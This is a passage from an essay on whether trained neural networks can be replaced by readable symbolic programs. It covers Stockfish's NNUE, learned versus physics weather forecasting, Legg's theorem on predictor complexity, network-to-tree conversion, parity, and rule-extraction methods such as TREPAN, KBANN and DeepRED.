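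In August 2020, the volunteers added a small neural network that could do the same job. Its inputs are basic facts such as where each piece stands, and its first layer adds up weights for these facts, much as the digit network adds up weights for inked squares. When a knight moves, the program can subtract the weights for its old square and add those for its new one instead of recomputing the whole sum. This makes the network fast enough to use inside a search. It was trained on evaluations that a moderately deep search had produced for millions of positions, so it learned to guess immediately what the program would otherwise find by looking ahead.

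In a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. With half a point for a draw, it scored 63.04 per cent. If $s$ is the score as a fraction, the difference in Elo is

$$d=400\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}$$

which comes to about 93 points. A second test, with more time and eight processor threads per program, gave about 89.

The old hand-written evaluation stayed in use for a while. A change later that August used the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material and the old evaluation otherwise. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, this made the program up to 10 per cent faster and gained 20 Elo. The old evaluation also handled some endings better than the network. If White has only a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board, and the bishop can't control the corner where the pawn would promote, Black can draw by getting its king into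 that corner. NextChessMove's *Use classical eval for Bishop vs Pawns* records that the network could not recognise these draws, so a volunteer switched back to the old evaluation for such endings.

In July 2023, Stockfish's volunteers deleted the hand-written evaluation, which made up about a quarter of the code and added only about 2 Elo, mainly by evaluating lopsided positions quickly. They had kept it partly in the hope that it would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but according to the note in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, this had not happened. *SF wiki exploration* quotes Stockfish's documentation as putting the old evaluation about 250 Elo behind the network, which means an expected score of 19 per cent against it. The comparison is a little unfair, because the volunteers had frozen the old code in 2020 and kept improving the network.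 A defender of the slower symbolic route could call this an example of talent leaving symbolic work. But the first 93 points came when the network was new and the hand-written evaluation had years of tuning behind it.

Some explicit knowledge later returned to Stockfish. *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a forum thread, reports that a programmer added a simple count of material in September 2023 to save time. The next release, Stockfish 16.1, replaced this count with a second, smaller network for positions that are easy to decide. Stockfish 18 tells the main network directly which pieces are under threat, a concept beginners learn. Together with other changes, including a more refined search, this made it up to 46 Elo stronger than version 17 in Stockfish's own tests. People can still read the code that chooses which positions it examines, more than 500 million per second on the best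 hardware.

Explicit methods are more accurate than any network in one part of chess, positions with seven pieces or fewer. People have computed tables that give the correct result for more than 400 trillion of these positions. But the tables are no more an explanation than the table of all possible drawings on the digit grid.

### Weather forecasting

In 1904, the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather by solving the equations of motion and heat for the atmosphere. Weather services have done this with computers since the 1950s. The physics model with the best reputation is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It divides the atmosphere into cells about 9 kilometres across. It starts from an analysis, a best estimate of current conditions that combines new observations with an earlier forecast,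 and calculates how the atmosphere changes in small time steps. A cloud is usually smaller than a cell, so programmers have to add approximate formulas for clouds and other small processes.

Smaller cells would help, but the amount of computation rises quickly. Halving the width of the cells quadruples the number of columns of air and usually requires time steps half as long, so the computation increases about eightfold. By the same reasoning, cells 1 kilometre wide would need about 729 times as much computation as cells 9 kilometres wide.

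A learned weather model does not use the equations. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that it is trained to predict the next analysis from the current one, and that it forecasts several days ahead by running repeatedly on its own output. They also report that the first such models tended to produce fields that were too smooth. Training that minimises squared error favours this smoothing. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing a wind of 30 metres per second to that town and 10 to the other. A forecast of 20 for both towns leaves out the storm and is never right, but its squared errors always total 200. A forecast that picks one town has no error half the time and a total of 800 the other half, which averages 400.

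ECMWF began running its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), for daily use in February 2025, and added an ensemble version (many forecasts that differ slightly, to show the uncertainty) in July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's errors are typically 5 to 15 per cent lower than the physics model's for forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. Its rain forecasts are as good as those the physics model makes half a day to a day later. It also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but underestimates their strength. The physics model has improved too. An upgrade in November 2024 brought the largest improvement in its ensemble forecasts of the upper air since 2011.

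Kocsis and Baran (2026), however, in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared both ensembles with wind measurements from 9,246 stations between July and November 2025 and found the physics model substantially better at every forecast range. ECMWF's advisory committee had noted that the learned model was better on wind, especially over Europe. Some of this disagreement may come from the size of AIFS's grid cells, which are about 31 kilometres across, because the wind at one station can differ a lot from the wind over an area that big. When Kocsis and Baran statistically corrected both models for their past errors, most of the difference between them disappeared.

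### Hurricanes and record heat

The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its daily work in 2025. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared the season's forecasts with where the storms actually went. In the Atlantic, the average errors in position, in nautical miles, were:

| Forecast | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
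| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Human forecasters | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| European physics model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| US physics model | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 |

At three days, the DeepMind model's error was about half that of the US physics model. At five days, it was only slightly more accurate than the European model, although that comparison used only 59 forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, the DeepMind model was clearly the best at five days, with an error of 87.3 against 136.1 for the European model. But a regional physics model predicted wind strength there better, with a five-day error of 12.0 knots against 16.7. So the better method depended on what people wanted to know, even for the same storms in the same season.

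Results from 2026 look similar. Up to 6 September, the DeepMind model predicted wind strength about as well as the official forecasts, and a weighted combination of models did best, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In October, the conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while the DeepMind model correctly predicted Florida from the start. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry said that forecasters don't know why such a model gets a forecast right or wrong.

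A neural network has done better than a physics model at forecasting record heat, where one might expect physics to have its biggest advantage because equations hold outside the range of past data and learned patterns may not. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined temperatures in 2022 that broke local records for the month and time of day. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for DeepMind's WeatherNext 2.

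Earlier work had reached the opposite conclusion about records. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the conflict to the scoring. If people score only the occasions when a record fell, false alarms don't count, so a model can predict records all the time without penalty. The physics model tended to win on that measure, while the learned models generally won on measures that included false alarms. But one of those measures can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, which may favour models that predict fewer records. Wessel and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing ensembles with ensembles. Their result is good evidence against the idea that learned models must fail on unprecedented heat, though it covers only one year and one kind of extreme.

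The physics ensemble can also be corrected statistically, with a short, readable formula that adjusts its average and spread using past errors. For temperature three days ahead, this correction improved a standard score for probability forecasts by 14 per cent, more than half the 25 per cent improvement from WeatherNext 2. It also matched the learned models on how many records the whole ensemble missed, but did not match them on the overall scores for extremes.

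### How much the weather networks owe to physics

Learned weather models also depend on the physics models they compete with. Several of the best known, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, were trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which uses a physics model to fill in the gaps between observations. Most also start each forecast from an analysis, an estimate of the current weather that a physics model helped produce. ECMWF designed the second version of its learned model, AIFS, released in 2026, to benefit from improvements to the physics system's analysis. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) describes ECMWF's work on networks that forecast directly from observations. If these networks succeed, the daily forecast will need much less physics.

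For now, ECMWF runs both. AIFS produces forecasts ten times faster than the IFS and uses about a thousandth of the energy, but ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* still calls the physics model indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere with the rest of the Earth system. AIFS also works with much less detail than the IFS, with cells more than three times as wide and 13 vertical levels instead of 137. A physics model this coarse would also need little computing, but its forecasts would be worse. The network has apparently learned regularities in the weather at this scale that nobody has managed to write as equations. DeepMind's cyclone model has cells of 28 kilometres, and according to ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026), its accuracy surprised scientists, who only partly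 understand it.

### Three reasons to use a network

These fields differ in whether theory determined the right answer and whether people already had a workable way to get good answers from it.

| Field | Did theory determine the answer? | Was there a good explicit method? | What the network replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | No | No | A missing theory |
| Protein structure | Yes, in principle | Only for some small proteins | A missing solution method |
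| Go | Yes | No | A missing solution method |
| Chess | Yes | Yes | A calculation too costly to do in full |
| Weather | Largely | Yes | A calculation too costly to do in full |

The categories overlap a little, because simulating a large protein also takes too much computation and forecasters have no exact theory of clouds. But chess programmers and forecasters already had programs that gave good answers, whereas nobody had a reliable program for translation, Go or large proteins.

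The bridge view explains why networks won in translation, where people had no theory to compute with. It explains their success in protein structure prediction and Go only if "theory" includes methods for finding answers. In its simple form, it doesn't explain chess or weather forecasting, where people already had explicit programs based on good theories and networks still overtook those programs on most measures.

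A supporter of the bridge view can reply that people lacked a different kind of theory. Chess players know the rules but have no exact account of what makes a position good, and meteorologists have no equations for weather in 28-kilometre cells that work as well as the networks do. This is reasonable, since scientists have found such shortcuts before. The gas laws, for example, give the pressure in a tyre without tracking individual molecules. But the reply also makes the historical claim very hard to refute, because whenever a network wins, someone can say that people were missing a theory of whatever shortcut it found.

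The reason for using a network also affects what a symbolic replacement would have to achieve. A readable program that translated as well as a network would be a great advance even if it were slow, because nobody has one. Forecasters already have a readable program based on physics. To replace AIFS, a program extracted from it would have to be readable, keep most of its accuracy, and still need little computation.

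## How short a symbolic replacement could be

A program that replaced AIFS or a language model would have to be short enough to read, or at least divide into parts that are. Both sides cite theorems to argue about whether such programs exist. The theorems are correct, but they show less about real networks than people often infer.

### Description length

The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million bits that alternates between 0 and 1 has a tiny description length, because one line of code prints it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a description length of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one in 500 of those strings can be produced by a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string.

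The choice of programming language changes the description length by at most about the size of an interpreter. Even an interpreter of 100 million bits would be tiny compared with GPT-3's weights, which take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each.

Those 2.8 trillion bits are roughly an upper limit on the description length of GPT-3's weights. The true length could be far shorter, but no general method can compute it. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those may still be running with no way to tell whether they will ever finish.

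### Legg's theorem

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered programs that read a sequence of bits and predict the next bit. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data.

Even so, no predictor can learn every sequence that a program can generate. Given any predictor, one can build a sequence whose next bit is always the opposite of its prediction. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 at first and then expects each bit to repeat the one before:

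| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Actual bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The predictor is wrong every time, although the sequence just alternates. A cleverer predictor leads to a less obvious sequence, but the recipe is the same: run the predictor and flip its answer. The sequence therefore needs a program only a few lines longer than the predictor. If $K(p)$ is the description length of the predictor $p$, and $K(\omega)$ is that of the sequence $\omega$, then

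$$K(\omega)\le K(p)+c$$

where the constant $c$ covers the extra lines.

Suppose $p$ can learn every sequence with a description length of $n$ or less. It can't learn $\omega$, so $K(\omega)$ is greater than $n$, and therefore $K(p)$ is greater than $n-c$. This proves Legg's theorem, that a predictor able to learn all sequences up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. Making the predictor random doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability.

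Legg also described a predictor that comes close to this minimum. Let $h$ be the number of programs of at most $n$ bits that keep producing output forever. The predictor runs all programs of at most $n$ bits side by side until $h$ of them have produced enough output. It then picks one whose output matches the data so far and copies its next bit. These instructions are short, and nearly all of the predictor's complexity is in $h$, which takes about $n$ bits to write down and which no general method can compute. So a program can be very complex in Legg's sense without having many parts.

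Legg also proved that, beyond some value of $n$, nobody can prove that any particular program learns all sequences up to complexity $n$. He put that value at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of language and axioms. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor that the proof was about. The program would then be a short description of a very complex predictor, which is a contradiction. A safety plan like Tegmark and Omohundro's therefore can't rely on a proof that a system is a universal learner of this kind, though it could still use a proof that an addition program adds correctly.

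### All sequences and our world

Legg's theorem is about predictors that can learn *all* sequences up to some complexity. A simple predictor can learn particular sequences that are far more complex than itself. For example, if a sequence starts with a billion coin flips and continues with zeros forever, a program that always predicts 0 will learn it. The theorem therefore sets no minimum length for a program that predicts English text or the weather.

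Sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely slow to generate. Legg showed that one short, fixed predictor can learn any sequence whose $n$th bit some program generates in fewer than $2^n$ steps once $n$ is large enough. The predictor tries all programs of up to $n$ bits and follows the first that fits. It is impractical, since with 100 bits of data it might need about $6\times10^{60}$ steps. But it is short, so the theorem that powerful predictors must be complex doesn't imply that a predictor of anything people are likely to encounter must be long. Legg noted that the theorem still holds if the measure of complexity includes running time, but then a powerful predictor can count as complex because it is slow, even if it is short.

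Legg's theorem also has little to do with facts such as the colour of tires. His predictor reads the data as it goes along, so what it learns from the data doesn't count towards its length. The complexity he proved necessary is information that the predictor could not get by observing the sequence. 1a3orn's point about perplexity is a better argument for Byrnes's view that learned knowledge is bulky because the world contains so many separate facts.

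Cole Wyeth, who had doubted Ruthenis's agenda, used the theorem more broadly in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, an essay he described as intuitive speculation with some mathematical support. He summarised the theorem as saying that a predictor has to be roughly as complex as the sequences it can learn. This holds only if the predictor can learn all sequences up to that complexity, as the billion coin flips show. He then applied the theorem to language models. Their training algorithm is fairly simple, he wrote, but people mostly care about how well a trained model learns from the text in its prompt, and a trained model is highly complicated. That is true, but the theorem would explain it only if the model could learn every sequence up to some very high complexity, which nobody has shown language models can do.

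Wyeth also cited Blum's speedup theorem, which says that for some problems, any program can be replaced by a much faster one. A commenter explained that the faster programs replace long calculations with stored tables of answers. The seven-piece chess tables similarly save an enormous search but take up a great deal of space. This supports Wyeth's suspicion that algorithms become more complicated as they approach the best possible performance, though Blum's problems, like Legg's sequences, are artificial.

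A program that has to be long may still be readable, as Ruthenis's comparison with Wikipedia suggests, because description length doesn't measure how hard each part is to follow.

### Compressed knowledge and noise

Wyeth's other argument applies directly to readability. An object that is already as compressed as possible looks like noise, because any pattern in it would allow a shorter description. Wyeth suggested that if understanding is a kind of compression, gaining deep knowledge is like filling one's brain with white noise that only the right machine can run.

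A zip file illustrates his point. In an English novel, "q" is nearly always followed by "u" and the same names appear hundreds of times. Zipping the novel removes much of this repetition and leaves bits that look almost random. Readers rely on repetition, and programmers rely on meaningful names and familiar conventions, all of which take up space. Code golf, the practice of writing the shortest possible program, produces unreadable code for the same reason, so Ruthenis would probably have to accept a longer program to get a readable one.

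But a compressed description can be easy to understand. Newton's law of gravitation, $F=Gm_1m_2/r^2$, has almost nothing left to remove, and students can read it because it is short and they know the notation. A billion symbols written just as densely would be much harder to understand.

Present-day networks are also far from fully compressed. Engineers often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and lose only a little performance. Extreme compression is therefore probably not the main reason these networks are hard to read.

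### Turning a network into a tree

Some networks have exact symbolic equivalents that a program can write out. 1a3orn's example was the decision tree, and a network with two inner units is enough to show how the conversion works. His units were rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace a negative total with 0. Two of them can compute "exclusive or":

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad \text{output}=a-2b$$

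The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 when both inputs are 0 or both are 1. The equivalent tree asks whether each unit's total is positive:

```
Is x1 + x2 > 0?
  no:   output 0
  yes:  Is x1 + x2 > 1?
          no:   output x1 + x2
          yes:  output 2 - x1 - x2
```

In the last branch both totals are positive, so the output is $(x_1+x_2)-2(x_1+x_2-1) = 2-x_1-x_2$. The tree gives the same answer as the network for every pair of numbers, including fractions. It has three endings, or leaves, because $b$ can't be positive when $a$ is zero.

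Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, described how several common kinds of network are equivalent to decision trees. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves this for every feedforward ReLU network (one whose signals pass from layer to layer without loops). *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives an algorithm for constructing the tree from a network's weights.

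A decision tree that replaces a ReLU network may need exponentially many leaves. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) showed that $M$ units are enough to represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves. For 300 units, this is about $2\times10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The tree can be much smaller if the network has few inputs. With two inputs, a layer of 20 units divides the plane with 20 lines into at most 211 regions, so the tree needs at most 211 leaves. With 20 or more inputs, the tree may need all $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 leaves.

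The tree's description length is hardly greater than the network's, however big the tree is, because a short program can generate the tree from the weights. The tree can therefore have a modest description length and still be far too long for anyone to read when written out. Its questions may not be readable either. In a tree made from a network that classifies photographs, each question could be whether a weighted sum of thousands of pixel values is positive.

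### Parity in different languages

How long a symbolic program has to be also depends on what its language can express. A string of bits has odd parity if it contains an odd number of 1s. One simple language for this task is disjunctive normal form, a list of rules in which each rule gives the required values of some of the bits. The answer is "odd" if at least one rule applies. For three bits, the list is:

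```
x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 0
x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 0
x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1
x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 1
```

Every rule in such a list must mention every bit. Suppose one left out $x_3$. Flipping $x_3$ in a string that fits the rule changes the parity, but the rule still applies, so it must be wrong for one of the two strings. A rule that mentions every bit covers only one string. Half of all strings are odd, so $n$ bits require $2^{n-1}$ rules, and 20 bits require 524,288. In *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean*, Wesonga (2026) directed AI coding agents in writing a version of this proof that a computer could check.

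In Python, the whole list comes down to `sum(bits) % 2`. Other ways to write the same function fall in between or do even worse:

| Way to write the parity of 20 bits | Size |
|---|---|
| Decision tree that asks about one bit at a time | 1,048,576 leaves |
| Disjunctive normal form | 524,288 rules |
| Nested formula of "and", "or" and "not" | at most 2,000 operations |
| Decision tree that can ask about the sum of the bits | 21 leaves |
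| ReLU network with one hidden layer | 20 hidden units |
| Python | one line |

The first tree has to test all 20 bits, because if it omits one, it will be right exactly half the time. The other tree needs only one leaf for each possible sum from 0 to 20. Wesonga also checked the construction behind the nested formula, which needs at most $5n^2$ operations, and showed that a formula with a fixed limit on nesting depth eventually needs more operations than any power of $n$.

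The network in the table extends the one for "exclusive or". Networks can also use more units than they need. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) describes a general way to compute the parity of $k$ bits with $2^k$ units, or eight units for three bits. Adding up the bits first reduces this to four units, but the paper's trained networks did not learn the four-unit solution.

Rule lists can be much shorter if some errors are acceptable. *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020) shows that 1,024 rules are enough to compute the parity of 20 bits correctly for three-quarters of all strings. One such list outputs "odd" if the first ten bits or the last ten have odd parity. Each half needs 512 rules, and the output is wrong only when both halves have odd parity.

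Someone who knew only rule lists might conclude that parity is irreducibly complex, even though it is trivial to describe using addition. So the choice of symbolic language can matter at least as much as the choice between symbols and weights. This supports the bridge view, because researchers who fail to find short rules for a task may just be missing the right operation. But people knew about odd and even numbers long before anyone wrote parity as a list of rules, and nobody knows whether a similarly useful concept exists that would make faces or ordinary English easy to describe.

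### Small transformers and huge automata

In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) found even larger differences for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One of their comparisons was with the finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in.

Suppose a program should accept a text only if it lists all the four-bit numbers in order, from 0000 to 1111. A transformer can check that each number is one higher than the one before. For $n$-bit numbers it needs only a few more parts, but the shortest text it accepts contains $2^n$ numbers. By arranging such lists in rows and having the transformer compare each entry with the one above it, Bergsträßer and colleagues built fairly small transformers that accept no text shorter than $2^{2^n}$ symbols.

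If a finite automaton accepts any text, it accepts one no longer than its number of states. So an automaton that accepts the same texts as the transformer needs at least about $2^{2^n}$ states, which for $n=10$ is a number with 309 digits. Linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "every b comes right after an a", is more compact. Its formulas sometimes have to be exponentially larger than the transformer, but never more than exponentially larger.

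These results come from a simplified transformer in which each position looks up exactly one other position, and from tasks designed to produce a large difference. A short Python program could also check that a list counts upwards. The results are therefore a good reason not to expect people to turn a language model into a readable automaton, but they don't rule out a readable program.

### Finding and checking short rules

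Even if a network has a short list of rules, finding the list may take too long. *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) is an early study of this problem. A logic puzzle called satisfiability shows why the problem is hard. The goal is to determine whether any choice of true and false meets every condition in a list, such as "A is true or B is false". Known methods can take exponentially long on the hardest puzzles, and most computer scientists think that no method is fast for all of them.

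In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) shows how to turn any puzzle that asks for an input meeting $q$ conditions into a network. Each condition gets a unit that reaches 1 only when the condition is met. The last unit adds up these values and subtracts $q-1$, so the network outputs 1 only if the input is a solution. If the puzzle has no solution, the output is always 0, and the shortest list of rules for when the network outputs 1 is empty. A method that could quickly find the shortest list for any network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle.

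Wurm used this construction to show that checking an extracted rule can be just as hard. The rule "the output is always below 1" is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. One counterexample disproves the rule, but confirming it requires ruling out every possible counterexample. Researchers had been extracting rules from networks for about 30 years, but Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to analyse how hard they are to verify.

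Explaining a single decision can be harder still. One kind of explanation is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the network's answer whatever the other inputs are, such as the fewest pixels that guarantee its label for a photograph. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, it is hard even to find a set within a factor of nearly $\sqrt{n}$ of the smallest size, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For a photograph with 10,000 pixels, that factor is about 100.

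Switching to symbols doesn't necessarily make these problems easier. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) proves that finding the smallest explanation of a decision is also hard for decision lists, collections of trees and rules in disjunctive normal form. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that languages that can express things more briefly tend to be harder to analyse. Checking whether two finite automata accept the same texts is fairly quick if their next state is always determined, but the same check for two of the simplified transformers can take double exponential time under standard assumptions. If a ReLU network is turned into a decision tree, one can check a rule leaf by leaf. Each leaf is easy to check, but there may be $2^M$ of them.

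These hardness results are about the worst case. They rule out a method that quickly finds the shortest rules for every network, but they leave open how well people can do with the networks they train. Wurm's network is difficult to analyse because someone built a difficult puzzle into it, and a network trained on photographs or text may be much easier. People also rarely need the shortest rules. A list twice as long as the shortest, or one that disagrees with the network on a few rare inputs, might still be very useful.

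## Rules and formulas fitted to a trained network

Since the late 1980s, researchers have written programs that turn trained networks into rules. To make the rules readable, most of these programs allow some disagreement with the network, so their output is a surrogate for it. To judge a surrogate, one needs to know its length, accuracy and fidelity to the network. The older programs either learn rules from the network's answers or work out a rule for each unit in the network.

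### Learning from the network's answers

An ordinary program for growing decision trees soon runs out of examples. If it starts with 303 patients and every question divides them evenly, only about 19 remain on each branch after four questions, which is too few for choosing a fifth question well. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, solved this by using a trained network as a source of extra examples. Their program, TREPAN, builds a tree in five steps:

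1. It runs the network on every training example and replaces the original label with the network's answer.
2. It chooses which branch to extend next. A branch's score is the share of all cases that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. If half of all cases reach branch A, with 10 per cent disagreement, A scores 0.05. A branch with a tenth of the cases and 40 per cent disagreement scores 0.04, so the program extends A first.
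3. It makes up patients who fit the answers so far until the branch has at least 1,000 examples. It then looks for the question that best separates the network's positive cases from its negative ones.
4. It tries to improve that question by turning it into a count, such as "Are at least two of these three conditions true?"
5. It closes a branch once the network gives nearly all the examples there the same answer, and stops completely at a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

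Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on predicting heart disease, recognizing two kinds of DNA region, and predicting the party of US politicians from their votes. They compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns from the data alone. The networks were tiny by today's standards, with at most 40 hidden units.

| Task | Network accuracy (%) | C4.5 accuracy (%) | TREPAN accuracy (%) | TREPAN fidelity (%) | Questions, C4.5 | Questions, TREPAN |
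|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Party membership | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The most striking result was on the protein-coding task, where TREPAN's tree was more accurate than C4.5's and far shorter. Some of the difference in length came from counting questions, which combine several conditions into one. But TREPAN's tree also had fewer conditions in total, with 36 compared to 155 for C4.5 and 455 for another program that used counting questions without a network. On a small scale, this is what the bridge view predicts, because the network helped to find short rules that programs working from the data alone had missed.

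The promoter result shows how much accuracy and fidelity can differ. The tree agreed with the correct answers more often than it agreed with the network. There are only two possible answers, so either the tree or the network must be right whenever they disagree, and the figures imply that the tree corrected about 60 per cent of the network's mistakes and made new mistakes on nearly 9 per cent of all cases. Someone who used this tree to explain a particular error by the network would often be misled.

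TREPAN's invented patients are another weakness. The program picks each feature separately, so it can combine an elderly patient's age with a young athlete's heart rate. The network will still give an answer, but its training provides no reason to expect a sensible one. Craven and Shavlik also had to restrict which counting questions could follow one another, because inventing a suitable patient could otherwise become one of the logic puzzles that make rule extraction hard in the worst case.

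### Reading the units

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) made a network's units easier to interpret by giving them meanings before training. Their system, KBANN, starts with a specialist's rules, which may be incomplete or partly wrong. It creates a unit for each conclusion in the rules, with large weights on the connections that come from the rules and small weights on the others. Training on examples then adjusts the weights, and a separate program turns the trained network back into rules.

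That program treats every unit as either on or off. Suppose unit A has connections of weight 2 from B, C and D and of weight −2 from E, and switches on when the total exceeds 3. Older methods would list every combination that is sufficient:

```
A if B and C and D
A if B and C and not E
A if B and D and not E
A if C and D and not E
```

Such lists grow so quickly that Towell and Shavlik had to limit the search, and they still got about 300 rules for each of two tasks in molecular biology. Their own method groups connections of similar weight, gives each group its average weight, drops the groups that make no difference, and retrains only the thresholds. For unit A, it produces the single rule that A is true if at least three of B, C, D and "not E" are true. They reported that these rules came close to the network's accuracy and did better than rules that other programs had corrected without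 a network.

KBANN is a small but complete example of recoding, in which rules went into a network, training improved them, and rules came out. But the labels on the final rules are right only if each unit keeps its original meaning during training. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were usually quite stable. Units in a network that starts from random weights have no meanings to keep, and superposition makes it unlikely that each will acquire just one.

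*DeepRED*, by Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, extended unit-reading to networks with several hidden layers. It describes each layer in terms of the layer before it, then substitutes one description into the next until the rules use only the network's inputs. If a rule uses three units, and each unit has four alternative rules, the substitution can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, and a further layer multiplies them again.

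Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bern2Edge*, give figures for DeepRED and two newer methods on one task, which is to tell gamma rays from other particles using ten measurements from a telescope:

| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRED | 5,143 | 5.43 | 78.7 | 89.3 |
| ECLAIRE | 396 | 3.82 | 84.6 | 89.4 |
| Bern2Edge | 44 | 1.86 | 84.4 | 91.8 |

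DeepRED averaged about 28,000 conditions for a network with ten inputs. The number of rules varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9,799. Results from ECLAIRE, which also extracts rules from the layers, show that most of this size was unnecessary.

The newest method looks better still, but the comparison is biased in its favor. Gamal El-Din and colleagues first trained a new, smaller network whose units have response curves that are easy to divide into ranges, so their rules imitate that network rather than the original. A single condition can also involve a weighted sum of three measurements, and a small decision tree handles any case that no rule covers, but the 44 rules are still few enough to read.

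Rules are also easier to prove things about than networks. Gamal El-Din and colleagues allowed each measurement to be wrong by up to a twentieth of its standard deviation. They could prove that no such error would change the rules' answer in 42.7 per cent of the cases that the rules covered and classified correctly. They could prove the same for the network behind the rules in only 16.0 per cent of those cases. Some of the difference may come from the methods of proof, which tend to be more conservative for networks.

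### Finite automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its state, after each one. It resembles a finite automaton, except that the automaton has a fixed number of states and the network's numbers can take almost any value. Researchers therefore tried running a network on many strings, grouping similar states together, and treating each group as one state of an automaton.

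Suppose a network has learned to recognise strings with an odd number of 1s, and one of its numbers is near 0.1 after an even count and near 0.9 after an odd count. Grouping gives an automaton with two states:

| Current state | After reading 0 | After reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

The automaton can work better than the network. If the network's number drifts slightly towards 0.5 with each symbol, the network will fail on long enough strings, but the automaton will not. Giles and colleagues reported in 1992 that automata extracted from their networks often classified new strings better than the networks did.

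Grouping gets difficult as networks grow. Dividing the range of each number in half gives 1,024 groups for a state of ten numbers and about $10^{30}$ for a state of 100. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) avoided a fixed grid by proposing a small automaton, searching for strings on which the automaton and the network disagreed, and refining the automaton where necessary. One of the paper's networks recognised simple email addresses and had made no mistakes on its test set, but the search soon found that it wrongly accepted "25.net". The surrogate was most useful here where it disagreed with the network, because the disagreement exposed a fault that testing had missed.

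Extracting a finite automaton fails when a task requires unlimited memory. To check whether brackets balance, a program has to track how many are open. A network can store this count in one number that rises and falls, but a finite automaton needs a separate state for each depth, so every test with deeper nesting adds another state and the extraction never finishes. A short program with a counter can handle any depth, so the problem is partly a poor choice of symbolic language, as with parity and lists of rules. MIPS, a later system that turns small recurrent networks into Python, also converts their states into discrete ones first.

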